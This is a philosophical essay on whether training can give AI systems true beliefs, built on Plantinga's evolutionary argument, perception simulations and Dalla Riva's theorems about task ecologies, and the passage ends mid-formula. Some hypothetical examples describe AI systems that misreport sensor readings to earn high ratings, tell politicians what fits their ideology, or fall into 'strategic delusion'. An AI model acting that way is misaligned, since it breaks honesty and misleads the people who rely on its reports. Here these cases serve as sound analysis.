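# Can human developers make it likely that AI systems have true beliefs?

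## The argument that developers can steer AI toward true beliefs

Developers train an AI system by running it, scoring its output, and adjusting its internals so that high-scoring outputs become more common. The score depends only on the output, so the right output gets the same score whether the belief behind it is true or false. Natural selection raises the same problem, because it acts on what organisms do and affects their beliefs only indirectly. It is therefore an open question whether AI systems will come to have largely true beliefs about the world as they become more capable.

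One hopeful answer, which we can call the guidance argument, is that AI systems will probably have largely true beliefs because human developers steer their early development. Most biologists assume that nobody steered evolution, but developers do steer AI. They want accurate systems, and they can check many of the answers. This brief version of the argument leaves out a good deal, though it sounds close to obvious. Much of what it leaves out came up earlier in a debate about evolution and God, where a guiding designer has the role that developers have here.

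### Plantinga's doubt

Philosophers of religion call this worry the evolutionary argument against naturalism, where naturalism is the view that there is no God or anything like God. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga argues that anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution has a reason to distrust their own mind. A faculty such as memory or perception is reliable if the great majority of the beliefs it produces are true. Plantinga argues that the probability that human faculties are reliable, given naturalism and given that they evolved as current theory describes, is either low or inscrutable, meaning that nobody can say what it is.

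The argument starts with natural selection, which favours organisms that behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce. Their mental states affect selection only by changing what they do. Plantinga quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who says that a nervous system's main job is to get the body where it should be to feed, flee, fight and reproduce. A species' survival shows that its members behaved adaptively, but whether it also makes their beliefs likely to be true depends on how their beliefs are related to their behaviour.

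One possibility is that the content of a belief (what the belief is about) has no effect on behaviour. On the materialist picture, a belief is a structure of neurons that moves muscles through its electrical and chemical properties. Plantinga argues that the muscles would have moved in the same way if the same structure had meant something else. Whether a belief is true depends on its content, so on this view selection cannot favour beliefs for being true. He thinks that materialism probably leads to this view.

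Plantinga's best-known example is directed against the common-sense view that people act as they do because of what they believe. Paul, a prehistoric hominid, survives by running away from a hungry tiger. A true belief about tigers would make him run if he also wants to live, but so would many other pairs of belief and desire. Perhaps Paul would love to be eaten but doubts that this tiger will eat him, so he runs off to look for one that will. Or perhaps he thinks the tiger is a large pet, wants to stroke it, and believes that the way to stroke it is to run away from it.

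Plantinga sees that telling one of these silly stories for each action does not show that most of a creature's beliefs could be false at once. The errors have to be systematic, so he imagines that Paul thinks every plant and animal around him is a witch and can refer to them only as witches. Paul's beliefs "that witch has ripe fruit" and "that witch bites" are then false, yet he eats and flees just as well as a neighbour who believes in trees and snakes.

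Plantinga puts numbers on all this. With C for the claim that content affects behaviour, the probability of reliable faculties is a weighted average:

P(R | N&E) = P(R | N&E&C) × P(C | N&E) + P(R | N&E&not-C) × P(not-C | N&E)

Plantinga fills it in as 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, which comes to 0.41. He means the numbers as rough illustrations and calls the very idea of a calculation laughable. The total is low almost entirely because of the 0.7, the probability that the content of beliefs doesn't affect behavior. If that were 0.1, the 0.3 would become 0.9 and the total would rise to 0.83. The tiger example, the part of the argument that people remember, accounts only for the gap between 0.9 and 1, though Plantinga says he grants the 0.9 as a concession.

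He thinks a low or unknown figure matters because where a faculty came from affects whether we should trust it. He imagines a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates modern technology and makes at least some of the instruments unreliable. The buyer cannot tell how likely this one is to work, so they should not rely on it without another source of information about the temperature. Much the same would be true of an AI system if we knew only that it had scored well at something.

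### Law's reply

Some materialists answer that a belief's content is a complicated neural property and therefore affects behaviour. Plantinga replies that the property would have the same effects whether the content was true or false, so each belief has a 50% chance of being true. For a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three-quarters of them are true is then below 10^-58. This figure depends heavily on the beliefs being independent, but beliefs that come from the same pair of eyes tend to be right or wrong together. The more interesting objection is to the assumption that each belief has a 50% chance of being true.

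Law, in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, denies that one can attach any content one likes to a neural structure regardless of the behaviour it causes. He suggests thinking of a state's content as determined by a points system. No single property is essential, but causing a certain behaviour in a certain situation adds points for some contents and subtracts points for others. Suppose that a state, together with a strong desire for water, makes a person walk five miles south. That state scores well as the belief that there is water five miles south and badly as the belief that there is water five miles north. If the only water is to the south, the person survives, and the belief is true. A person whose state makes him walk north dies of thirst, and he probably believes, falsely, that there is water to the north.

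So selecting for the right behaviour is, to some degree, selecting for true belief. Law adds that this holds even if content never causes anything, because he suggests that the link between content and behaviour is conceptual, so that part of having a given content is tending to produce certain behaviour. He allows that Plantinga might yet show that no such links exist, but the idea that they do is widespread and does not depend on materialism.

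This argument removes most of the force of the 0.7 in Plantinga's sum, since the truth of beliefs is no longer left to chance even if their content doesn't affect behaviour. It is less effective against the Paul stories, because they vary the desire along with the belief, while Law's walker has a fixed desire, thirst. Such pairs of belief and desire can produce the same behaviour in one situation but different behaviour in others. For example, a Paul who wants to be eaten will eventually meet a tiger that he thinks will eat him, and he won't run away. How much variety it takes before false beliefs become a disadvantage is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied by simulating selection on one task and on many. Paul's belief in witches is harder to rule out, because it makes no difference to what he does in any situation.

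### A designer in charge

Plantinga's argument applies only to *unguided* evolution. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Plantinga (2000) considers the alternative that a being made human faculties and intended them to give knowledge. He holds that if such faculties work as intended, they very probably produce true beliefs on the topics their maker had in mind. The maker could still have used evolution, because directing it toward truth removes the doubt about whether the faculties are reliable.

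The guidance argument has the same structure, with developers in place of God. Developers purposefully choose the data, set the tasks and decide what earns a high score.

Not everyone agrees that developers' purposes decide the outcome. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolutionary forces will influence which AI systems succeed and spread, even with human oversight. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and they do not find his argument compelling as it stands. In a talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry suggests that a better analogy is the domestication of animals, in which breeders made dogs friendly and obedient by choosing which ones to breed.

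This exchange is about drives such as self-preservation and dominance, and the analogy with dogs does not carry over well to beliefs. Breeders can see whether a dog bites, but they never had to find out what a dog believes and could not have bred for its beliefs directly. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* is closer to Plantinga's argument. It takes evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the evolutionary origin of a belief as a reason to doubt it, and applies them to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, so it addresses values rather than factual beliefs.

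Another old objection, which critics have raised against Plantinga, is that a designer need not aim to give its creatures true beliefs. In the scripture that Plantinga accepts, God lets a lying spirit speak through King Ahab's prophets (in the First Book of Kings) and sends some people a strong delusion so that they believe a falsehood (in the Second Letter to the Thessalonians). A scripture without such passages would not show that the designer is honest either, since a deceiver would leave them out. Even a benevolent designer might judge that its creatures are better off with comforting false beliefs.

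A version of each of these points applies to developers. A company can want its system to be pleasant, persuasive, or unlikely to cause a scandal, and these aims differ from wanting it to be right. The company's own statement that it wants accuracy is weak evidence that it does. But developers' aims are easier to check than God's, because an outsider with access can examine the training data and the instructions to raters, and can test the finished system.

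Developers are also worse placed than an omniscient designer because they have to find out which beliefs are true, using faculties that evolved. If Plantinga's conclusion held in full, a developer who accepted naturalism would have no reason to trust any check on an AI's answers, and so could not use the guidance argument. Anyone who uses it must already think, perhaps for Law's reasons, that human minds are reliable enough to test those answers. They can still accept Plantinga's more modest point that success at a task does not by itself guarantee true belief.

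### The argument in five premises

Developers steer a language model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. The model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that computes a probability for each possible next word in a text (strictly, each fragment of a word). In pretraining, a procedure changes the weights slightly after each prediction to make the word that actually came next more probable. After enough text, the model has learned a great deal about the things people write about, along with many of their mistakes. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, collect ratings of its answers from people or other programs, or give it problems and score the results. The score is called the reward, and the person or program that assigns it is the evaluator. Further changes to the weights make high-reward outputs more likely. The evaluator normally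 sees an answer or an action, and sometimes a written chain of reasoning, so the model's beliefs affect the reward only through these.

The guidance argument has no canonical statement. The version here is a reconstruction, though its parts turn up separately in print.

1. *Aim.* Developers want the systems they build to have accurate beliefs.
2. *Checking.* On a wide enough range of questions, developers can tell true answers from false ones.
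3. *Incentive.* Training rewards accuracy, or rewards something that a system cannot do well without accuracy.
4. *Generalisation.* A system that is accurate on the questions developers checked is also accurate on the ones they did not check.
5. *Persistence.* Later development, including further training and competition between systems, keeps the accuracy that early development produced.

Therefore AI systems will probably have largely true beliefs.

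The point about deceiving designers bears on *aim*, which is probably true for most subjects. A company that sells a coding assistant, for example, loses customers when the assistant is wrong about code. *Aim* is more likely to be false where the truth is unwelcome to the developer. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp*, an essay about relying on AI systems for advice on the risks of very fast AI progress, warns that developers have an incentive to train away whatever concerns their systems express about AI development. A system trained this way could give excellent answers about chemistry but useless ones about whether its developer should slow down.

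*Checking* is the premise that most sharply distinguishes developers from natural selection. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which looks at how automated research could improve tools for reasoning, observes that it is hard to push quality very high without a way of assessing it. Human judgement is the basic way to assess it, but becomes disproportionately expensive as machines take over more of the surrounding research. Some claims will also be beyond human evaluators however much developers spend. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) compare the position evaluators will eventually be in to that of a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. How to handle answers that developers cannot verify is a separate research problem.

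Two different arguments support *incentive*. The direct argument is that evaluators reward true answers and penalize false ones. The indirect argument is that a system cannot do well at other tasks while it is wrong about the world. Chalmers (2025) mentions both in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, noting that post-training rewards true answers and that, even before post-training, the best possible performance at predicting the next word may require generally true beliefs. He adds that training rewards truth imperfectly, which leaves room for much unreliability.

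*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the indirect case more forcefully. Eratosthenes worked out the size of the Earth from shadows and trigonometry. A developer who wanted to keep an AI system from learning that the Earth is round would also have to keep it from learning about shadows, tides, hurricanes and trigonometry, which would cripple it. On this account, skill at prediction comes with general machinery for noticing anomalies and tracing them to their source. This is persuasive for facts that have many observable consequences, such as the Earth's shape, which affects the distances between cities. But Paul's witches conflict with nothing that he will ever observe, so skill at prediction doesn't protect against believing in them.

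If the indirect case is strong enough, *aim* and *checking* matter much less. A trading program that can make money only by forecasting prices needs accurate forecasts whether or not its owner cares about truth. The direct case needs both premises, because rewarding true answers works only to the extent that the evaluator is able and willing to recognise them.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* examines whether AI agents could carry out safety research beyond what humans have managed. It proposes withholding the research published between 2020 and 2025 and seeing how much of it the agents can discover for themselves. This would test whether their ability generalises beyond the training tasks, but not whether they report their findings accurately. The essay imagines agents that have gathered superhuman knowledge about the minimum wage but give politicians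 whatever fits the ideology of the day, because their training rewarded reasoning that looked reasonable to humans. It considers it plausible that this would happen by default.

In that example, the beliefs stay accurate outside the checked area but the reports do not. The opposite worry is that the beliefs themselves stop being accurate there. This worry has a precedent in Plantinga, who points out that even if survival required true beliefs, it would require them only about matters connected with survival, not about philosophy or advanced mathematics.

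*Persistence* has received the least direct attention in the literature. The guidance argument claims only that developers steer *early* development, so it needs some assurance about what happens later. Boudry's dog breeders, by contrast, never stopped choosing which dogs to breed. Hendrycks's argument is about drives, but it gives a reason for concern here too. If the systems that spread are the ones that attract users and money, a somewhat less accurate system may spread because it is cheaper or more agreeable, whatever its first developers intended.

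The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is about 0.59. This limits how much support the guidance argument can give its conclusion. The conclusion itself could be more probable, since AI systems might have largely true beliefs for reasons unrelated to guidance.

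### True beliefs, true statements and honest ones

The conclusion is about beliefs, but what developers check are mostly statements. Getting from statements to beliefs takes some care with terms.

Here, a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and that the system uses to choose its outputs or actions. A credence is a degree of belief, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which in a neural network would lie in the weights, from momentary judgements, which would lie in the network's activity as it runs.

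Evans and colleagues define three properties of a system in terms of what it states, what it believes and what is true:

- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.

In practice the first two come in degrees, since nothing that makes many statements is right every time.

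Suppose an AI system monitors a refrigerator full of vaccines, and the temperature inside is 5 degrees. If the system believes the temperature is 5 but reports 12, perhaps because alarming reports earned high ratings, it is not deluded about the temperature, but it is neither truthful nor honest. If a broken sensor leads it to believe and report that the temperature is 12, it is honest but deluded and untruthful. If it believes the temperature is 12 but reports 5 to avoid raising an alarm, its report is true but dishonest.

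A belief can also be true by luck. A belief is truth-tracking if it would have been different had the facts been different. A system that assumes every day that the refrigerator is at 5 degrees, without checking the sensor, is right today, but it would have believed the same thing if the refrigerator had failed overnight.

Calibration is different because it concerns many claims rather than one. A system is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the claims it holds with 70 per cent confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. A calibrated system can still know very little about any particular day. If the refrigerator is cold enough on 70 per cent of days, a system that puts the chance at 70 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the staff learn nothing specific about today's vaccines.

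Under the definitions of Evans and colleagues, a system that is honest and undeluded is also truthful. For the guidance argument, developers need to reason in the other direction, from true statements to true beliefs. That conclusion does not follow even for a system that is both truthful and honest, because the system may have any number of false beliefs that it never states. A system that says nothing at all counts as truthful and honest whatever it believes. The inference holds only if the system also states everything it believes on the matters in question, because then, if its statements are true, its beliefs are too. Questioning a system widely brings it closer to meeting this condition, but only on the topics the questions cover.

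Wrong answers are also ambiguous evidence of what a model believes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of asking language models what happens when someone breaks a mirror. A weaker model answers that the mirror is broken, and a more advanced one answers that seven years of bad luck follow. The blog's author imagines that the advanced model would call this a superstition if asked directly whether it was true, though he says he had not tried it. If it did, its first answer would not show that it believed in the bad luck.

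Rewarding honesty might clear up these ambiguities by letting developers infer a system's beliefs from its statements, but Evans and colleagues point out that it can also make those beliefs less accurate when the evaluator is wrong. Suppose that training rewards honesty and also, through the evaluator's mistake or bias, rewards a particular false statement. A system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. This risk is one reason they prefer standards that compare statements with the world over standards that compare statements with beliefs. Another is that nobody has a dependable way to determine what an arbitrary AI system believes.

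### Whether AI systems have beliefs at all

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that language models have no beliefs for developers to influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition of a belief as a mental state, an attitude that someone has toward a proposition. On this definition, if language models have no minds, they have no beliefs. A related objection is that only things that interact with the world and can discover they were wrong about it have beliefs, and a model that only predicts text never does this. This second objection is much weaker once developers connect a model to tools, cameras or robots, as some of the sceptics acknowledge.

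Chalmers suggests avoiding the dispute over minds by speaking of a system's models, goals and probabilities instead of its beliefs, desires and credences, and defining the new terms so that they do not require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the temperature in this sense. The guidance argument works equally well with these terms. If an AI system runs a power grid, the accuracy of its model of the grid matters just as much whether or not the model is a belief in the full human sense.

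Another common objection is that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs. Chalmers answers that people give plenty of wrong answers too. If a model consistently gives the same answer to a question, he takes that to suggest a belief, which is true or false depending on whether the answer is correct. If the answer changes with the wording of the question, the model probably has no settled belief, which he compares to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing in humans. The conclusion of the guidance argument is therefore easier to satisfy than it looks, because a system could have largely true beliefs simply by having few settled ones. Such a system would be a poor adviser on everything else.

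Sceptics also say that a language model has learned to predict words, not to say what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, think that the sceptical arguments they examine rest on a philosophical mistake. In many situations, we should expect a system to track the truth in order to achieve some other goal, so a model trained for something other than truth may still have beliefs. They conclude that whether a given model has beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

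*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief-like representation. *Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly correct on matters one would expect the model to know about. *Coherence* requires its contents to be consistent, so that the model does not represent both a claim and its negation as true. *Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, and *use* requires the representation to help produce what the model does. A pattern that researchers can detect in the network but that does not affect its output would fail the use criterion, however well it matched the facts.

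If a state must be mostly accurate to count as belief-like, as the accuracy standard requires, then the conclusion that AI systems have largely true beliefs is partly true by definition. Law's reply to Plantinga has a similar effect, since it also makes wholesale error hard to describe as belief. Neither makes a system more trustworthy, because a system whose internal states were mostly wrong would count as having few beliefs but would still give bad answers.

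*Superficialism About Belief* describes theories of belief that go further and count only surface facts, such as how a thing behaves and would behave. On such a view, a figure of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted and reacted as a believing person does. If that is right, Plantinga's gap between correct behaviour and true belief becomes much narrower, because a system that would behave correctly in every possible situation could not have false beliefs. But developers observe only the situations that come up in training and testing, and a system that behaves perfectly in all of those may still have false beliefs that would show in its behaviour elsewhere.

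## Simulated organisms selected on one task or on many

Researchers have simulated organisms that perceive an invented world, act on what they perceive, and leave more offspring when they act well. They use these simulations to find out how varied the organisms' tasks must be before false beliefs become a disadvantage. Because the researchers know the true state of the invented world, they can compare it with what the surviving organisms perceive. Perception is simpler than belief, but a simulated perception fits the broad definition of belief used here.

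### Seeing payoffs instead of amounts

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues simulated games in which players compete for territories. Each territory holds between 0 and 100 units of a resource, but a player sees it only as red, yellow, green or blue. The payoff is highest near 50 units and falls with more or less than that. Water works similarly, since an animal can die of thirst or drown.

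One type of player sees the amounts as accurately as four colours allow. Red covers 0 to 25, yellow 25 to 50, green 50 to 75 and blue the rest. When this player sees yellow or green, it knows roughly how much is there, but in either case the payoff could be close to the maximum or less than a quarter of it. The other type has colours that follow the payoff. It sees blue for amounts near 50, green for a band on either side, and red for both extremes. This player can't tell a shortage from a glut, but it nearly always knows which territory to take. Over many random runs, it drives the accurate player to extinction.

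In another simulation from the same group, robots evolve how they see. They collect cans on a grid of 100 squares. A square holds from 0 to 10 cans, and collecting them earns 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 or 0 points respectively. A robot sees each square as red or green, and eleven genes determine which colour goes with which number of cans, giving 2,048 possible ways of seeing. The first generation had random genes. After 500 generations, the skilled robots all saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans in one colour and 2 to 8 cans in the other. If every number of cans is equally common, this separates squares worth 0.5 points on average from squares worth 6.6. Separating 0 to 5 cans from 6 to 10 would give a robot more information about the number of cans but hardly help it choose squares, because the averages would be 4.8 and 3.8 points.

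Hoffman calls his general conclusion the interface theory of perception. The icon for a text file on a computer screen may be blue and rectangular, though the file is neither. The icon is useful partly because it hides the computer's circuits. According to the theory, human perceptions of space, objects and colours are icons of this kind. Hoffman's *The Interface Theory of Perception* claims that accurate perceptions are never fitter than equally complex perceptions tuned to payoff, and that accurate perceptions die out faster as complexity increases.

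Prakash, Hoffman and others later formalized the idea as the "fitness beats truth" theorem. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* explains why it holds. A perceiver tuned to payoff and an accurate one have the same limited number of signals. The one tuned to payoff uses all of them to mark differences that affect its fitness, while the accurate one uses some of them on differences that don't. The argument assumes that signals are scarce, that there is one payoff function, and that perceiving payoff differs from perceiving the truth. If more of the resource were always better, perceiving the payoff would be nearly the same as perceiving the amount, and in Hoffman's simulations accurate perceivers had a chance only in that case.

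The assumption of a single payoff function matters most, as a small example shows. Suppose that a resource comes in four equally common amounts, 10, 40, 60 and 90, and that a creature has only two signals. It could use one signal for 40 and 60 and the other for 10 and 90, or one for 10 and 40 and the other for 60 and 90. The table gives the average payoff of the amounts that share each signal, on two tasks.

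| Code | Task 1: payoffs 10, 40, 40, 10 | Task 2: payoff equals the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Middle (40, 60) against extremes (10, 90) | 40 against 10 | 50 against 50 |
| Low (10, 40) against high (60, 90) | 25 against 25 | 25 against 75 |

The middle-against-extremes code works perfectly on the first task, where the low-against-high code is useless. On the second task, only the low-against-high code helps, and it is imperfect because it doesn't distinguish 10 from 40. To do as well as possible on both tasks, a creature has to tell all four amounts apart.

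In this example, the second task alone requires four signals, because each amount has a different payoff. But a set of tasks can also require more signals than any one of them does alone. Suppose the second task instead gives a payoff of 1 for amounts above 50 and 0 for the rest. Each task then requires only two signals, but no two amounts have the same payoffs on both tasks, so a creature that faces both still needs four.

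### Several tasks for one pair of eyes

Real animals have many goals. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stick, which looks the same whether someone wants it as kindling or as a weapon. Psychologists call perception "cognitively impenetrable" when a change of goal doesn't change it. If one way of seeing has to serve every goal, a way of seeing that is ideal for one goal may leave out information needed for another.

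Berke and colleagues tested this with evolutionary simulations in which creatures with fixed perception faced a growing number of independent payoff functions. As the number grew, the difference between perception tuned to payoffs and accurate perception disappeared. Selection still acted only on fitness, but it now favored creatures that saw the world more or less as it was.

Hoffman and a co-author, Singh, had expected otherwise. In 2012 they saw no reason in principle why serving more payoff functions should make perception more accurate, though they said the question would stay open until someone built detailed models. Hoffman's group had also found that adding territories and resources to its simulated worlds hurt the accurate players. The two findings are compatible, because a more complex world with one fixed way of scoring gives an accurate perceiver more useless detail to represent,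 while new goals can make that detail useful.

An animal's needs can also change during its lifetime. In the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, the psychologist Hummel imagines that the right amount of a resource is 50 on Wednesday and 75 on Thursday. An animal whose perception tracks the amount can adjust, but one whose perception tracks only Wednesday's payoffs can't, because it can't tell 25 from 75.

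Others have argued that Hoffman's result depends on how simple his creatures' environment and choices are. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, model a more realistic environment, in which a strategy that preserves the structure of the world wins in the long run. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few actions to choose from. An animal moving its limbs through space has an enormous number of options at every moment, and he sees no way for it to choose well without an accurate model of where things are.

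### Which differences selection preserves

Berke and colleagues had simulations but no proof. *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint by Dalla Riva that has not been peer reviewed, gives a proof for any single way of encoding the world that has to serve a range of tasks.

The theory starts from a measure of how much the tasks distinguish two states of the world. For states a and b, and a task f that pays f(a) in one and f(b) in the other,

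σ²(a, b) = the average, over all tasks, of (f(a) − f(b))²

Common tasks count for more in this average. If σ²(a, b) is zero, the two states have the same payoff on every task that comes up, and a creature loses nothing by treating them as one. If it is above zero, the tasks *separate* the two states, and merging them makes the creature's estimates of its payoff less accurate. Dalla Riva measures this inaccuracy as the average squared error when the creature estimates its payoff from the signal it receives. He proves that this error is zero if and only if the code merges no pair of states that the tasks separate. He calls such a code ecologically veridical, which means accurate about everything that makes a difference to the creature's tasks.

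In the four-amounts example with the two tasks in the table, σ² is above zero for every pair, so only a four-signal code has zero error. With two signals, the best code depends on how often each task comes up. If the tasks are equally common, separating low from high gives an average squared error of 225, the lowest of any two-signal code, while separating middle from extremes gives 425. The code tuned to the first task is best only when that task makes up more than about 78 per cent of the mix.

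Hoffman's result is then a special case. With only one payoff function, a code that merges all states of equal payoff has zero error, but so does a fully accurate code if there are enough signals for it. Accurate codes lose in Hoffman's games because there are too few signals. Dalla Riva also shows that adding tasks to the ones a creature already faces can increase the number of distinctions it needs but never reduce it. If the creature needs more distinctions than its signals can represent, it has to give up some, starting with those that matter least to its payoffs.

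In Dalla Riva's model, the population moves toward the best code it can reach by mutation, which may not be the best one overall. He also ran simulations with 11 states and 11 signals, enough for full accuracy, using six families of tasks. The results depended mostly on the smallest σ² in each family, which measures how much the tasks distinguished the two states that were hardest to tell apart. In the family where this was about 1.0, around 63 per cent of the population ended up fully accurate. In a family where it was 0.22, about 17 per cent did. In the other four, where it was below 0.05, almost none did, because mutations scrambled the weakest distinctions faster than selection could restore them.

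Two results matter for the guidance argument. First, giving the creatures more tasks per generation made almost no difference within a family. If a distinction hardly affects the payoff in any of the tasks, selection does little to preserve it, however many tasks there are. Second, average error was low in all six families and, if anything, highest in the one with the most accurate creatures. Creatures in the other families were merging states that hardly differed in payoff, so their mistakes barely reduced what they earned. Dalla Riva warns against treating low error as evidence of accuracy, and the same warning applies to a developer looking at a high test score.

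The theorem also doesn't determine what the signals mean. A code can use a different signal for each of the four amounts, and swapping the signals doesn't change its error. The theorem therefore supports the claim that selected creatures will have truth-tracking states, at least for differences that matter to their tasks, but it doesn't show that the content of those states is true. For example, Plantinga's Paul makes all the distinctions his neighbours make, even though he thinks that everything around him is a witch.

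Hoffman and his colleagues defend a version of this point in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, where they say that space, shape, position and colour are the wrong vocabulary for describing reality. Dalla Riva's theorem doesn't refute this claim, but the claim is now a much weaker reason to distrust perception. If a creature's perceptions differ whenever the world differs in a way that matters to it, it can find food, predict and plan, whatever vocabulary correctly describes reality. If Law is right that content depends partly on behaviour, the gap between useful and true perceptions narrows further, because a signal that appears exactly when there are 40 units and leads to the right action for 40 units plausibly means "40 units".

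### Can a false belief be useful?

In the examples so far, false perceptions survived because they took few resources or did no harm. The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in 2009 whether evolution also produces false beliefs that are beneficial in themselves. They excluded both delusions caused by malfunction and ordinary errors caused by limited information, and looked for false beliefs that would have systematically helped our ancestors.

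McKay and Dennett argue that a policy of cautious action doesn't require a false belief. A creature that takes every rustle in the grass for a snake may outlive its calmer neighbours, just as a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast is better than one that stays silent during a fire. But someone can also jump away from a rustle while thinking that it is probably the wind.

Suppose that the chance of a snake is 5 per cent, that a bite reduces a creature's fitness by 100 units and that jumping away reduces it by 1. Staying put has an expected loss of 5, so a creature with an accurate credence jumps. A creature that puts the chance at 50 per cent also jumps, so selection on this task favours neither. Now suppose that the creature is sometimes carrying a pot of boiling water, so that jumping reduces its fitness by 20. The accurate creature then stays put, because 5 is less than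 20, but the fearful one expects a loss of 50 from staying, so it jumps and scalds itself. Once the losses vary, the biased belief is a handicap, and the better design is an accurate belief combined with a separate sense of how bad each outcome would be.

Dalla Riva makes a related point about scoring rules that punish some errors far more than others. He uses squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but he suggests that catastrophic penalties would only strengthen selection for telling the relevant states apart, since a creature that can distinguish snakes from wind doesn't need to fear both.

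McKay and Dennett thought that only positive illusions, people's somewhat inflated views of their own abilities and prospects, qualified among the candidates they surveyed. Such an illusion might help someone keep going after a setback, so the benefit would come from holding the belief rather than from using it to choose well. None of the simulations above could show such a benefit, because their creatures' perceptions affect fitness only through the actions they choose. The snake example is more relevant to AI systems. A developer who wants a cautious system can reward it across situations where mistakes have different consequences, and doesn't need to make it overestimate how likely dangers are.

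### What training text keeps apart

Pretraining a language model to predict the next word can be seen as training it on many tasks, because predicting the next word of a recipe requires different knowledge from predicting the next word of a court judgment. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) treats every context, meaning every stretch of preceding text, as a separate task, and applies the theory of perception to this set of tasks.

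The mathematics compares what a model could predict if it knew the true state of the world with what it can predict from its own coding of that state. Write W for the state, X for the model's code for it, C for the context and Y for the next word. Prediction loss is the penalty for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The lowest average loss that is possible with a given code is

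H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next word that remains even when the state is known, since people can continue a sentence in many ways. The second term, the excess loss, measures how much learning the state would reduce uncertainty about the next word for someone who already had the context and the model's code.

Suppose that a bakery is equally likely to be open or closed on Sundays, and that earlier text lets a careful reader work out which. If it is open, the sentence "On Sundays the bakery is ..." continues with "open" 90 per cent of the time and "closed" 10 per cent of the time. If it is closed, the percentages are reversed. A model that distinguishes the two states can reach an average loss of 0.47 bits on this word. A model that merges them can do no better than give each word a probability of 50 per cent, so its average loss is at least 1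 bit, which is 0.53 bits higher.

Dalla Riva proves that the excess is zero exactly when the model separates every pair of states that the training text separates. The text separates two states if the probabilities for the next word differ between them in some contexts that occur in training. This makes the *incentive* premise precise for pretraining and shows its limits. If people would write that broken mirrors bring bad luck whether or not it was true, those sentences don't separate a world where it is true from one where it is false. Only text that would differ between the two worlds, such as accident statistics, can separate them.

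Dalla Riva derives two kinds of failure from the theory, one of which comes from pressure toward simplicity. Suppose that a model receives a small penalty for every bit of information that its code carries about the state. It does best by dropping any distinction that improves its average prediction by less than the penalty for encoding it. Keeping the bakery's two states apart takes 1 bit and improves each relevant prediction by 0.53 bits. If only one prediction in a thousand is about the bakery, the average improvement is 0.00053 bits, so the distinction is worth keeping only if the penalty per bit is smaller than that. The model therefore drops rare facts first, even if they are important to the people they concern. Dalla Riva adds this penalty to the model by hand and doesn't claim that ordinary training imposes exactly such a penalty.

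The other failure occurs when people ask a model questions that depend on a difference between states that its training text never separated. The simplest model with zero excess loss in training merges those states, so it must have some excess loss on the new questions. Two models can also both have zero excess loss on the training text and still disagree about the new questions, because training didn't determine their answers. If a model with fixed weights responds identically to two states in every context, no prompt will make it tell them apart. Step-by-step reasoning can help a model use a distinction it already has, but it can't supply a missing one.

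### Tests on very small models

Dalla Riva tested these predictions on tiny language models and small collections of text. For most of the tests, the "state of the world" was the language of a passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* or the *Communist Manifesto*. When he calculated the excess loss directly from the texts, it matched the formula, as it had to if the proof was right. He also calculated which languages an ideal code would merge first as the penalty on using information rose. The order agreed with the theory at every step for the *Commedia* and at all but one step for the *Manifesto*. Because these calculations were for an ideal code, they don't show that a trained network would drop distinctions in the same order.

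For the second failure, he did use trained models. He trained several on English, French and German, then tested them on Italian, Finnish and the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script. Their loss was higher on the unfamiliar languages and higher still on the Voynich text. Almost any theory would predict this. The models' disagreement with one another also rose in the same order, which is more interesting because it fits the claim that training leaves answers to new questions undetermined.

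The theory also describes how later training can restore a lost distinction. Suppose that the original text separates two states by only σ₀², that some additional tasks separate them by σ₁², and that the model needs a separation of at least ε to keep them apart. If the additional tasks make up a fraction α of the mix, the separation becomes (1 − α)σ₀² + ασ₁². It passes ε when

α > (ε − σ₀²) / (σ₁² − σ₀²)

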